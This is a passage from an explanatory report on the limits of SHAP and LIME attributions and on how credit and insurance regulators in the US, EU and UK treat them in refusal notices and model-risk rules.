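A model trained on these records predicts a 50 per cent risk of admission for a patient who coughs. The average is 20 per cent, so SHAP gives coughing an attribution of +30 points. This describes the model correctly, and patients who cough do go to hospital more often, but it would be wrong to conclude that coughing causes the admissions. If the clinic gave all 200 coughing patients a syrup that stopped the cough and left the infection alone, the model would predict 25 admissions among them, but there would still be 100.

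Running the model directly does not help here, though it avoids some of the misreadings in earlier sections. Changing "cough" to "no cough" lowers the prediction from 50 to 12.5 per cent, but that is only a fact about the model. Recording the infection might help, because a model that learned the true pattern would then base its prediction on the infection alone. For an infected patient, interventional SHAP would give 40 points to the infection and none to the cough. But the clinic would first have to know that infection was the cause and be able to measure it.

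SHAP's own documentation includes an article that warns against reading the scores as causal effects. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights* is by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including Scott Lundberg, one of SHAP's inventors. They simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription service, trained boosted trees to predict who would renew, and compared the SHAP scores with the true effects, which they knew because they had written the simulation.

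| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP scores | True effect on renewal | Reason for any difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | More reports, more renewals | None | Customers who need the product report more bugs |
| Discount | Bigger discount, fewer renewals | Small increase | Sales staff offer discounts to less interested customers |
| Advertising | More spending, more renewals | None | Spending goes with heavy use and recent upgrades |
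| Sales calls | Increase, but too small | Increase | The scores credit part of the effect to other contact with the customer |
| Economy | Better economy, more renewals | Increase | – |

A manager who read these scores as causes might introduce more bugs, cancel discounts and spend more on advertising. Introducing bugs is absurd enough for someone to question. Spending more on advertising is more dangerous because it looks plausible, and the company might not discover the mistake until it has spent the money.

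The model got the economy's effect on renewal right because the economy was unrelated to the other causes of renewal, whether or not the company had measured them. Dillon and colleagues say that features this independent are uncommon outside experiments.

For advertising, they recommend double machine learning. The analyst trains one model to predict advertising from the other features, and a second to predict renewals from those same features. She then checks whether customers who received more advertising than the first model predicted also renewed more often than the second predicted. In the simulation, this method correctly found no evidence that advertising affected renewals.

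The same method failed for discounts. It estimated a large negative effect because the company had no measure of how much each customer needed the product. In such cases the company needs some source of randomness, such as an experiment that offers discounts to randomly chosen customers. SHAP may still help identify which effects are worth testing.

### What training and better presentation could fix

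Some of these failures come from the method or the model it explains. Kaur and colleagues' data included education twice, which could split its credit between two columns, and even a careful user could not tell this from the scores alone. But a better chart could help. Dillon and colleagues used an option in the SHAP software that groups features carrying the same information about the outcome, and it showed that advertising overlapped with usage and upgrades.

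The jump at age 38 was different, because the plots showed it and people explained it away. Participants in Kaur and colleagues' study had tutorials but still missed most of the problems. Experience helped somewhat, as people who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to put the model into use. However, experience accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in confidence in the explanations and 7 per cent in confidence in the model. One person with two months' experience was worried by the jump in age, while another with four years' experience saw no "red flags" in plots with rearranged names.

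In the fraud study, professional analysts took about 12 per cent less time over a typical case than other participants but were not reliably more accurate. None of these studies randomly assigned people to a thorough course on SHAP, so they are better evidence about brief tutorials and ordinary experience than about what good training could achieve.

The best evidence that better presentation helps comes from *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Sixty people received explanations of image classifiers, made with SHAP, LIME and two other methods. One group could question a chatbot trained to discuss such explanations, another used a chatbot without that training, and a third read about the explanations on their own. The group with the trained chatbot improved most, both in understanding the explanations and in using them to choose the best of several AI models.

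That choice was a practical test, so the benefit went beyond liking the explanations. People in this group also came to trust the explanations more, which is an improvement only when the explanations deserve it. A chatbot can mislead people too. Zhang and colleagues removed false statements from the chatbot's training material with a filter that classified about 80 per cent of test statements correctly. A newer language model might do better than LLaVA-1.5, which they used.

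Better training or presentation can't make SHAP scores evidence about causes, because the scores lack the necessary information. But careful wording can discourage people from reading them as causal. "The model predicts a higher risk for patients who cough" is harder to misread than "coughing adds 30 points of risk". Researchers could easily adopt the first wording, and reviewers could insist on it.

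*Explanations are a Means to an End* suggests first running a trial without explanations when people make decisions with a model's help. The designers can then see what people miss on their own and choose the explanations that best provide it. If a fraud analyst already looks at the size and time of every payment, a chart that highlights them will probably not improve her decisions.

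## Giving rejected loan applicants their reasons

A rejected loan applicant in the United States will probably get a letter with a few short phrases, such as "length of credit history" or "too many recent applications", rather than a chart of SHAP scores. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its specific reasons or tell her she can ask for them. The same duty applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit.

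US courts have said these notices are meant to discourage discrimination, since lenders know they will have to explain a refusal, and to help applicants improve their credit or correct mistakes in their records.

### What the notice must contain

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, publishes an official commentary on each part of it. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must include every principal reason, even one with no obvious connection to credit risk, such as the age of the applicant's car. Regulation B also bars the lender from saying only that the applicant failed to reach the passing score. It doesn't set a number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

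The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, without adding that it was too short. The notice therefore names only the top few features and leaves out the sizes and signs of their SHAP scores. As a result, a small error that changes the ranking can matter more than a large one that doesn't.

Under the commentary, a lender that uses a credit-scoring system must give reasons that relate only to factors the system scores. This favours interventional value functions over conditional ones, because conditional attributions can credit a feature the model never uses and so give an applicant a false reason.

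### From attributions to reason codes

To produce a notice from attributions, a lender first chooses a person or group to compare the applicant with. It divides the difference between the applicant's score and the comparison score among her features, discards the features that helped her, and ranks the rest by how much they hurt her. It then translates the top few into standard phrases called reason codes.

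The CFPB lets a lender look for the features on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, either for people who only just passed or for all applicants. The lender can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. In a model that adds up separate points for each feature, each comparison is the same as interventional SHAP with that group as the background data.

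Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 58 out of 100, and an applicant scores 45. The average score is 70 among all applicants and 60 among those who only just passed.

| Feature | Her points | Average, all applicants | Difference | Average, just approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 18 | 27 | −9 | 21 | −3 |
| Card balances | 12 | 19 | −7 | 14 | −2 |
| Length of credit history | 8 | 13 | −5 | 14 | −6 |
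| Recent applications | 7 | 11 | −4 | 11 | −4 |
| Total | 45 | 70 | −25 | 60 | −15 |

The main reasons for one applicant's rejection are her payment record and card balances when she is compared with all applicants, but the length of her credit history and her recent applications when she is compared with people who were barely approved. Many of the people who were barely approved had also missed payments and built up card debt, so she differs less from them on those two features.

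A notice with four reasons would list all four features under either comparison. But a real model may have hundreds of features, and the choice of comparison can then determine which ones appear in the notice. The lender can choose either comparison, and the applicant cannot tell which one it used.

### Circular 2022-03 and the current rules

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addresses models so complex that lenders cannot accurately identify the reasons for a refusal. It concludes that lenders have the same duty to give reasons whatever technology they use, and that they cannot defend themselves by saying they don't understand their own models.

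The circular discusses post hoc explanations only in an endnote. The CFPB wrote that such explanations approximate models and that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximations, but it did not suggest how. It added that validation "may not be possible with less interpretable models".

The endnote's description fits LIME, whose linear model can be a poor approximation of the complex one, and KernelSHAP when it samples subsets of features. It fits exact Shapley calculations less well. In the example above, both sets of differences are exact and add up to the right total, yet they give different main reasons. To validate such an explanation, a lender would have to check its arithmetic and justify its choice of comparison.

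The CFPB withdrew Circular 2022-03 on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents, including a 2023 circular on how to use the sample forms for refusals. It gave general reasons for all the withdrawals in its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It wanted to keep guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and it was cutting back its own enforcement. It did not identify any error in Circular 2022-03, and it called the withdrawals "not necessarily final".

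Most of what the circular told lenders still applies, because it came from the Act, Regulation B and the official commentary. Its explicit statement that lenders must validate post hoc explanations no longer applies. A lender that gives inaccurate reasons because of its SHAP scores would still break the rule on accuracy, although the CFPB is now less likely to pursue it. Other federal agencies and the states share responsibility for enforcement.

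Regulation B changed in 2026, but the core changes do not concern the duty to give reasons. According to the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, they remove liability for neutral policies with unequal effects, narrow the ban on discouraging applicants, and restrict special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The new rule took effect on 21 July, and Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) lists court challenges that were still under way in late August.

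Some states are adding their own duties. Crosman (2026) explains in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show rejected applicants all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes. The state's rules count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). If an applicant is rejected because of a debt that belongs to someone else, seeing the data could help her more than an attribution, which can point her to her payment record but can't show that the record is wrong.

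### A method from Wells Fargo

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, adapted Shapley values to explain loan refusals. They worked in the Wells Fargo department that checks the bank's models. Their paper proposes the method but does not show that the bank adopted it. They rejected LIME because a refused applicant may be far from any approved one, and LIME's linear approximation of the model may fit well near the refused applicant but badly over that distance.

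Nair and colleagues use Sundararajan and Najmi's Baseline Shapley, comparing each applicant with a single reference case, one whose loan the lender would approve. The method takes $2^K$ runs of the model for $K$ features, which Nair and colleagues consider practical for up to about 20 features.

They tested it on simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers, each described by ten features. Their model was a neural network constrained so that, for example, more missed payments could never lower the predicted risk. On new data, it ranked customers by risk slightly better than an unconstrained network, scoring 0.797 against 0.787 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The simulated lender refused anyone with a predicted risk of default above 25 per cent.

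One refused applicant had a predicted risk of 85.8 per cent. Three of her top four features were different measures of overdue debts, so a notice based on the raw ranking would have given her nearly the same reason three times. Nair and colleagues therefore combined closely related features and treated each group as a single feature. Overdue debts then accounted for 76 per cent of the difference between her and the reference case, and the age of her oldest credit account for 30 per cent. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent because other features counted slightly in her favour.

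Grouping related features partly answers the objection by Kumar and colleagues that copies of a feature dilute its attribution. It also avoids some impossible combinations of values, since the related features change together. Comparing the applicant with an approved case addresses their complaint that the average prediction may be the wrong contrast. The calculation uses no random sampling, so it gives the same result every time.

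The choice of reference case remains a problem. The reference case in the test had every feature at its 75th percentile and a predicted risk of 1.6 per cent, against a limit of 25 per cent. Another refused applicant narrowly missed approval, with a risk of 29.4 per cent. On the method's log-odds scale, her shortfall was about 7 per cent of the difference that the attributions explained. The other 93 per cent was the gap between the limit and the much safer reference case. Nair and colleagues say their method works with any reference case, but this one differs considerably from both of the comparisons the CFPB describes.

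### How much the comparison matters

Agus Sudjianto, one of Nair's co-authors, and Denis Burakov later measured the effect of the reference. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, they simulated credit records and a lender that refused the riskiest fifth of applicants. They compared each of about 2,000 refused applicants with 50 people who had narrowly passed, chosen first at random and then for their similarity to the applicant in the features the model used.

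Changing the comparison cases changed the main reason for 32 per cent of refused applicants, even though both sets were people who had just passed. When Sudjianto and Burakov kept the same comparison cases but replaced the lender's model with the true risk formula, the main reason changed for only about 7 per cent. For this well-fitted model, the choice of comparison cases mattered more than errors in the model.

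One applicant was chosen as an example because her explanation changed so much. She had recently fallen seriously behind on a debt and was using 53 per cent of her card limit. When she was compared with the random group, her late payments were the main reason. Everyone in the similar group had also paid late, but they used only 27 per cent of their limits on average, so her card use became the main reason.

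The applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, and the age of her credit file was the second most important factor against her when she was compared with the random group. This attribution was correct, because the simulation was designed so that newer files were less risky for heavy card users. But a notice that said only "length of credit history" would almost certainly lead her to think her history was too short. The CFPB doesn't require lenders to say which way a factor counted, but this applicant would need to know.

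Constraints like those in Nair and colleagues' network would prevent this kind of reason. Nair and colleagues argue that lenders should require such constraints whenever experts know whether a feature should count for or against an applicant. They also object to models, such as boosted trees, whose predictions jump at thresholds, because two almost identical applicants can then get different decisions. They accept that these jumps may be small when a model combines many trees.

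Even a good group attribution may not be enough to decide what the notice should say. If card limit, balance and the share of the limit in use are grouped together, the group's score doesn't show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low. Sudjianto and Burakov leave that choice to the lender.

### Tests of commercial tools

Many lenders buy explanation software instead of writing their own. FinRegLab's *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023) evaluated tools from seven companies (Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI) and several open-source tools. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organization, ran the study with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford's business school. They published the results in April 2022 and updated them in July 2023.

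The study found that some tools could give lenders reliable information about complex models, but that no single tool was best for every legal requirement. This is evidence against the view that post hoc explanations of credit models are always worthless. It also means that a lender cannot rely on a tool's reputation when preparing refusal notices, and has to test the tool on its own model.

A workshop paper with the same title reports findings from the study on fair lending. Automated tools that search through many alternative models for less discriminatory ones improved measures of fairness. These tools change which model the lender uses, whereas an attribution only describes the model the lender already has, so they address discrimination more directly than reason codes do. A dishonest lender could also make reason codes look harmless, as Slack and colleagues showed with their disguised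 models.

Neither the Wells Fargo method nor a well-tested tool resolves the criticism that attributions are not advice.

### What European law requires

European law puts more emphasis on whether the applicant can understand the explanation. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation, people subject to certain automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough.

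The court ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against hers.

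Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that significantly affect a person and that an organization bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The organization must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. It can matter when a loan officer makes the final decision with the help of a score, because the data protection right mainly covers fully automated decisions.

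Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal did not change the date for Article 86, but it would also postpone the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Without a definition in force, a lender could argue that Article 86 does not yet apply to its system.

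Neither the ruling nor Article 86 mentions SHAP or any other attribution method. A bare list of scores seems unlikely to satisfy the ruling. "Credit history: −0.43" is short, but few applicants would understand it, and it doesn't show how the company used their data or how different data would have changed the result. The list would also leave out the AI system's role in the decision, which Article 86 requires lenders to explain. A lender could still use SHAP to find the main elements of the decision, then explain them in ordinary language and state the comparison group.

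Commentators disagree about how well technical explanations serve the law's purposes. Bordt and colleagues argue that post hoc explanations are unsuitable when the company and the recipient have opposing interests, because the company can choose among many possible explanations. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued for explanations that tell people what would have led to a different decision. The court's suggestion about different personal data is close to their proposal, though the court does not require explanations to take that form.

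### "Approved if your income were 5,000 higher"

A lender can tell rejected applicants what change would have got them approved, which Wachter and her co-authors call a counterfactual explanation. In the loan model from earlier sections, each extra $1,000 of income adds half a point to the score, so an applicant who is 2.5 points short would have passed with $5,000 more income and everything else the same. The lender can check this by running the model once, and the applicant can understand it without knowing about averages or Shapley values.

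Counterfactuals can point to quite different features from SHAP. The applicant in the table above scored 45 and needed 58. Suppose she could reach 58 by paying off her cards, which would add 8 points, and making no new applications for a year, which would add 5. Card balances had the smallest attribution in the comparison with people who had just been approved, because that attribution measures only the 2 points between her and their average. Paying off her cards would take her well past that average. The top reason in that comparison was the length of her credit history, which only time can increase.

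Usually many changes would lead to approval, so someone has to choose which to report. The numerically smallest change may be the hardest for the applicant to make, and a lender could pick one that hides an embarrassing reason. For example, it could tell a woman that she needed a higher income without revealing that a man with her income would have passed. A counterfactual also describes only a change in the model's inputs. If she takes a better-paid job to raise her income, her time with her employer resets to zero, and the model may count that against her.

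Nair and colleagues considered using the nearest approved case as their reference, which would give applicants this kind of information. But they cautioned that the boundary between approval and refusal is itself estimated from data, and that a reference that differs for every applicant may be hard to explain to customers. They also suggested limiting the search to features that a person can change more easily.

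In the United States, a lender could add a counterfactual to the list of reasons but could not safely replace the list with one. If a past bankruptcy was a principal reason for a refusal, the lender must disclose it, even though the applicant cannot undo it and could have passed with a higher income. The lender could send the principal reasons along with one or two realistic changes that it has checked on the model. It should also say how long those changes will be enough for approval, because an applicant may spend a year paying off her cards and then reapply after the lender has retrained its model or raised its passing score.

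## How firms and financial supervisors use the methods despite the criticisms

Most attributions never reach anyone outside the firm that calculates them. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed people from about 30 organizations, about 50 people in all. They found that the main users of explanations were the engineers who built the models, and that these engineers mostly wanted to find faults. Feature importance scores were the most common kind of explanation, and Shapley values were the most common way to calculate them.

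### How many firms use SHAP and LIME

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a more recent survey of 118 firms, which the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the regulator of how financial firms treat customers. Three quarters of the firms used AI. Of those, 81 per cent used some method of explanation, 72 per cent used feature importance (an overall ranking of a model's features) and 64 per cent used SHAP. SHAP is probably popular partly because TreeSHAP quickly explains gradient-boosted models, which made up 32 per cent of the reported uses of AI.

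These figures count firms rather than models, so a bank that runs SHAP on one fraud model counts the same as one that runs it on every credit decision. More than half of the firms used three or more methods, possibly because they distrust any single method, but the figures don't show their reasons. The data scientists in the study by Krishna and colleagues also used several methods, and some had no sound way to choose when the results conflicted.

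The Bank and the FCA published a new survey in October 2026. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of the survey's 196 respondents used AI, but cautions that the mix of firms and the questions had changed since 2024. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), generative AI makes up 56 per cent of the reported systems. In 2024, foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, made up 17 per cent of reported uses. SHAP could therefore remain as common as ever on credit and fraud models while covering a shrinking share of what firms call AI.

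For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 specialists in language technology, ten from industry and five from universities, between December 2023 and September 2024. All of them had used SHAP or LIME, but this doesn't show how common the methods are, because the researchers looked for people with experience of explanation methods. Eleven said the explanation methods they used did not meet their needs, yet they went on using them.

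Most of the interviewees' projects involved classification, such as detecting hate speech or matching CVs to jobs. One data scientist had found SHAP and LIME helpful for understanding why a model accepted or rejected a claim. But the interviewees considered them infeasible for large language models. Both methods run the model again for every perturbed input, and a large language model is slow and expensive to run. If each run takes two seconds, explaining one answer with 1,000 perturbed inputs takes more than half an hour.

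Large language models also make it harder to decide what to explain. A classifier produces a single number, such as the probability that a post is hateful, and SHAP can divide that number among the words in the post. A written answer has no such number, so the user must first choose one, perhaps the probability of a particular word. Dhaini and colleagues suggest that many tasks don't need a large language model, and that firms could use smaller models that they can still explain with the older methods.

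### Explanations for engineers and for customers

The engineers in Bhatt's study wanted to debug their models, whereas most of Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees wanted to justify a model's predictions to users, clients or regulators. An imperfect explanation is much less dangerous for debugging, because an engineer can test it. If an explanation of a fraud model gives the time of day a surprisingly high attribution, she can look at the records, change the time and run the model again, or retrain it without that feature. A false lead wastes some of her time. Kaur and colleagues showed that data scientists often explain away what they see, but they are at least able to check it. A customer usually can't, because they have only the explanation.

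The FCA's research note *Credit where credit is due* (2025) tested ways to explain AI's role in credit decisions to consumers. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA research note on AI's role in credit decisions* reports that people who learned more about the algorithm felt better able to judge its decisions but judged them worse on average.

In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and bad practice. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) lists the FCA's concerns, including technical explanations that customers can't understand and firms that assume AI-generated outputs are clear without testing them. These concerns fit the experiment's results, which may have influenced them. But the FCA's general rules already require firms to communicate in a way customers understand, so it could have reached the same view without research on explanations.

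### The Financial Stability Institute's proposals for banks

The fullest account of the problem from the supervisors' side is *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute. The institute is part of the Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks, and advises financial supervisors around the world. The paper gives its authors' own views and is not binding.

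Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five weaknesses of explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME. An explanation may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Small changes in the data can produce a very different explanation. An explanation may not hold for a wider population, there is no agreed way to measure whether it is correct, and a misleading one can look plausible. They take these points from academic critics, citing Bordt and colleagues and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, so in this case the link between the research and advice for supervisors is documented.

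The weaknesses of SHAP and LIME matter because of the rules on model risk, which is the potential for loss from a faulty or misused model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Many of these guidelines never mention explainability but implicitly require it, because directors must understand a model well enough to challenge it, developers must document its logic, and independent staff must judge whether it is sound.

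Those staff can read how many points each level of income is worth in a simple points-based model, but not in an ensemble of several hundred trees. They may use attributions instead, and any weakness in the attributions then weakens the bank's own checks. For example, a reviewer might use SHAP scores to confirm that a higher income never counts against an applicant, although the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues shows that such scores cannot guarantee this.

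Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that the rules require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain, because complexity raises a model's risk rating and a higher rating brings closer scrutiny.

Models from outside suppliers add to the difficulty, because the supplier may not reveal how they work. The Emirati rules treat a bought-in model as unfit for use if the bank does not fully understand it, while the American guidance of 2011 let banks rely more on comparisons with other models and on tests of how the output responds to changes in the input. The issue is growing in Britain, where outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the systems that firms rated most important in the 2026 survey, according to Lewis Silkin.

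Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that for critical decisions a bank should use an inherently interpretable model or explain a complex one with sufficiently informative methods, probably more than one. Supervisors could set stricter standards of explanation for riskier uses. They could also require developers to justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones under varied conditions.

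Their boldest suggestion is to let a bank use a model that falls somewhat short of the standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models. In return, the bank would have to test often whether the model's outputs stay consistent, monitor them in use, and strengthen its data controls and human oversight. It would also need automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme conditions, and for the most consequential uses it would have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly.

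Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would be stricter about models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses. They name Intesa Sanpaolo as one of the banks already using machine learning for this. They suggest allowing complex models only for certain types of risk, or setting a higher output floor, which limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its requirement, however well the bank explains the model. Basel III sets the floor at 72.5 per cent of the standard method's result. If the standard method puts a bank's risk-weighted assets at $100 billion and the bank's own model puts them at $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. With a floor of 85 per cent, it would have to use $85 billion.

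Most of these safeguards limit the damage a poorly understood model can do but don't improve the explanations. The consistency tests, for instance, apply to the model's outputs. A model can give the same applicant the same score every day while KernelSHAP, with a new background sample each time, gives a different main reason for it. Using several explanation methods also helps little unless the bank decides beforehand which question each one answers.

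Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also want supervisors to train their staff to understand what firms submit. Their own paper illustrates the need, because it incorrectly describes LIME as giving higher weights to the risk factors whose changes leave the output most similar. LIME weights the perturbed inputs by how close they are to the original case, and a factor that hardly affects the output gets a small coefficient. An examiner who relied on the paper's description could mistake the least influential factors for the most influential.

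### Guidance for insurers

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) sets global standards for insurance supervision. Its *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) offers insurers several ways to keep their systems explainable. They could use only simple models, use complex models only to challenge and refine traditional ones, or pair any complex model with a tool such as Shapley values or LIME.

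Insurers that choose the last option should consider and document the tool's limitations. If the risks are high or the tool has limitations, they could consider a simpler model instead. Read literally, the second condition is always met, because the IAIS states that even the best tools have relevant limitations, but the word "could" leaves the choice to the insurer. It is plausible that academic criticism influenced the paper's caution, but this passage does not attribute it to particular research.

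The IAIS also gives a sample explanation based on SHAP, in which an insurer tells a customer that her premium depended mainly on her driving history ("40% impact"), vehicle type (30 per cent) and location (20 per cent). It's easy to read but leaves out too much. SHAP produces positive and negative amounts relative to an average, and to turn them into percentages like these an insurer would probably drop the signs. Suppose the average premium is $1,000 and two customers have these attributions:

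| Feature | First customer | Second customer | Share, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving history | −$80 | +$80 | 40% |
| Vehicle type | +$60 | +$60 | 30% |
| Location | +$40 | +$40 | 20% |
| Everything else | +$20 | +$20 | 10% |
| Premium | $1,040 | $1,200 | |

Both customers would receive the same explanation. The first would probably conclude that her driving had made her insurance expensive, even though it had saved her $80. The insurer could avoid this by stating the amounts, whether each raised or lowered the price, and the average it used.

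### The American rules after April 2026

American regulators, by contrast, now ask for less. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had reviewed. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other AI models, so it still applies to a large bank's boosted-tree credit model.

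The agencies' guidance mentions explanation methods only once, and briefly. For some models, reviewers assessing whether the design is sound may find it more practical to use "interpretability measures" or compare the model with others than to examine the theory behind it. A bank could therefore include SHAP scores in its evidence or compare models instead. The agencies say that the guidance is not enforceable and that they will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law. Lenders still have a separate duty to tell rejected applicants why they were rejected.

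The OCC, which supervises national banks, also withdrew its examiners' handbook on model risk management in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). Seven months earlier, a paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited the handbook as an example to follow because it required a decision on whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its purpose.

The agencies attribute the revision to supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling. Nothing in their reasons suggests that research on the weaknesses of SHAP or LIME influenced it. They also announced plans to ask for public comments on how banks use AI, including the generative systems and agents that the guidance leaves out.

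### Models that don't need a separate explanation

Sceptics would rather avoid relying on separate explanations of complex models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argued that such an explanation can never match the model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

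This argument works best against simple substitute models, such as the one LIME fits. Exact SHAP values don't imitate the model, and the objection to them is that people draw conclusions the values don't support. Rudin's remedy in both cases is to use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. She would bar organizations from using a black box for these decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. As a milder alternative, she proposed requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable models on the same task. In *Explainable AI Policy*, Witzel, Gonnet and Snider likewise urge policymakers to challenge post hoc explanations.

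Agus Sudjianto worked on such models for banking while he was head of model risk at Wells Fargo. In *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (2021), he and Aijun Zhang argued that a black box with an added explanation can be harder to defend to regulators than a model whose structure people can inspect. One of their designs, GAMI-Net, is a neural network that can only take this form:

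$$f(x)=\mu+\sum_j h_j(x_j)+\sum_{j<k}h_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

Here $\mu$ is a constant, each $h_j$ is a curve that shows how many points the model gives for each value of one feature, and each $h_{jk}$ is a chart that shows the extra points for each combination of values of two features. The training procedure drops curves and charts that contribute little. The constant and the remaining curves and charts make up the whole model, so a reviewer can inspect all of it.

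The earlier loan example, with an applicant 40 points above the average, shows the advantage. If her two features are independent, a model of this kind would list 10 points for her income, 20 for her credit history, and 10 for having both. SHAP reports only 15 for income and 25 for credit history, which hides the interaction between them.

Sudjianto and his colleagues also released PiML, a free toolkit for building and testing such models. These publications document what the bank's specialists recommended, partly because they doubted post hoc explanations, but not which models the bank used for lending. The department did not reject Shapley values altogether, as Nair and colleagues' method for explaining refusals shows.

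### How much accuracy interpretable models lose

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data in tables with meaningful features. One of her examples is a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. Otherwise it predicts none. These few rules were about as accurate as the COMPAS risk score.

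Results on lending data were similar. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to explain a black-box model of home-equity loans. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead, and she and Joanna Radin later reported that the best black boxes and the best interpretable models differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point. In Nair and colleagues' simulated credit data, the constrained network ranked customers slightly better than the unconstrained one.

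The results for text are less encouraging. Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees reported that models designed to be explainable often performed worse, which they considered a serious obstacle in medicine and law, where users need both accuracy and explanations. The supervisors' literature is also divided. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues generally assume that complex models can perform better, but they cite a Canadian report that disputes whether such models always do. They also cite a 2025 study that proposes constraining a credit model's logic during training to improve both its predictions and its interpretability.

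So a lender with ordinary tabular data has little reason to expect a large loss, but it can't assume there will be none. It can measure the difference by training both kinds of model on its own records.

### The case for keeping complex models

Even a small gain can be worth having. If a lender makes 100,000 loans a year and loses $8,000 on each default, a model that reduces the default rate from 4.0 to 3.9 per cent would prevent 100 defaults and save $800,000 a year. It would also spare some borrowers debts they couldn't repay. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue on similar grounds that a ban on complex models could stop banks from managing risk and serving customers as well as they might.

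Interpretable models also have limits. A model with 100 curves and 50 charts of feature pairs can be inspected, but few people could keep all 150 in mind. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once. People can also overlook problems when using an interpretable model, as did some of the data scientists who missed the faults planted by Kaur and colleagues. If two features are nearly identical, an interpretable model may also rely on one rather than the other largely by chance.

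Firms increasingly want to judge a model by its results. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that banks and insurers, at meetings in late 2025, said the traditional emphasis on a model's inner workings was no longer tenable for increasingly complex AI. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what the systems can do. According to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), a working group on generative AI proposed to define explainability by outcomes, including whether a system behaves as intended.

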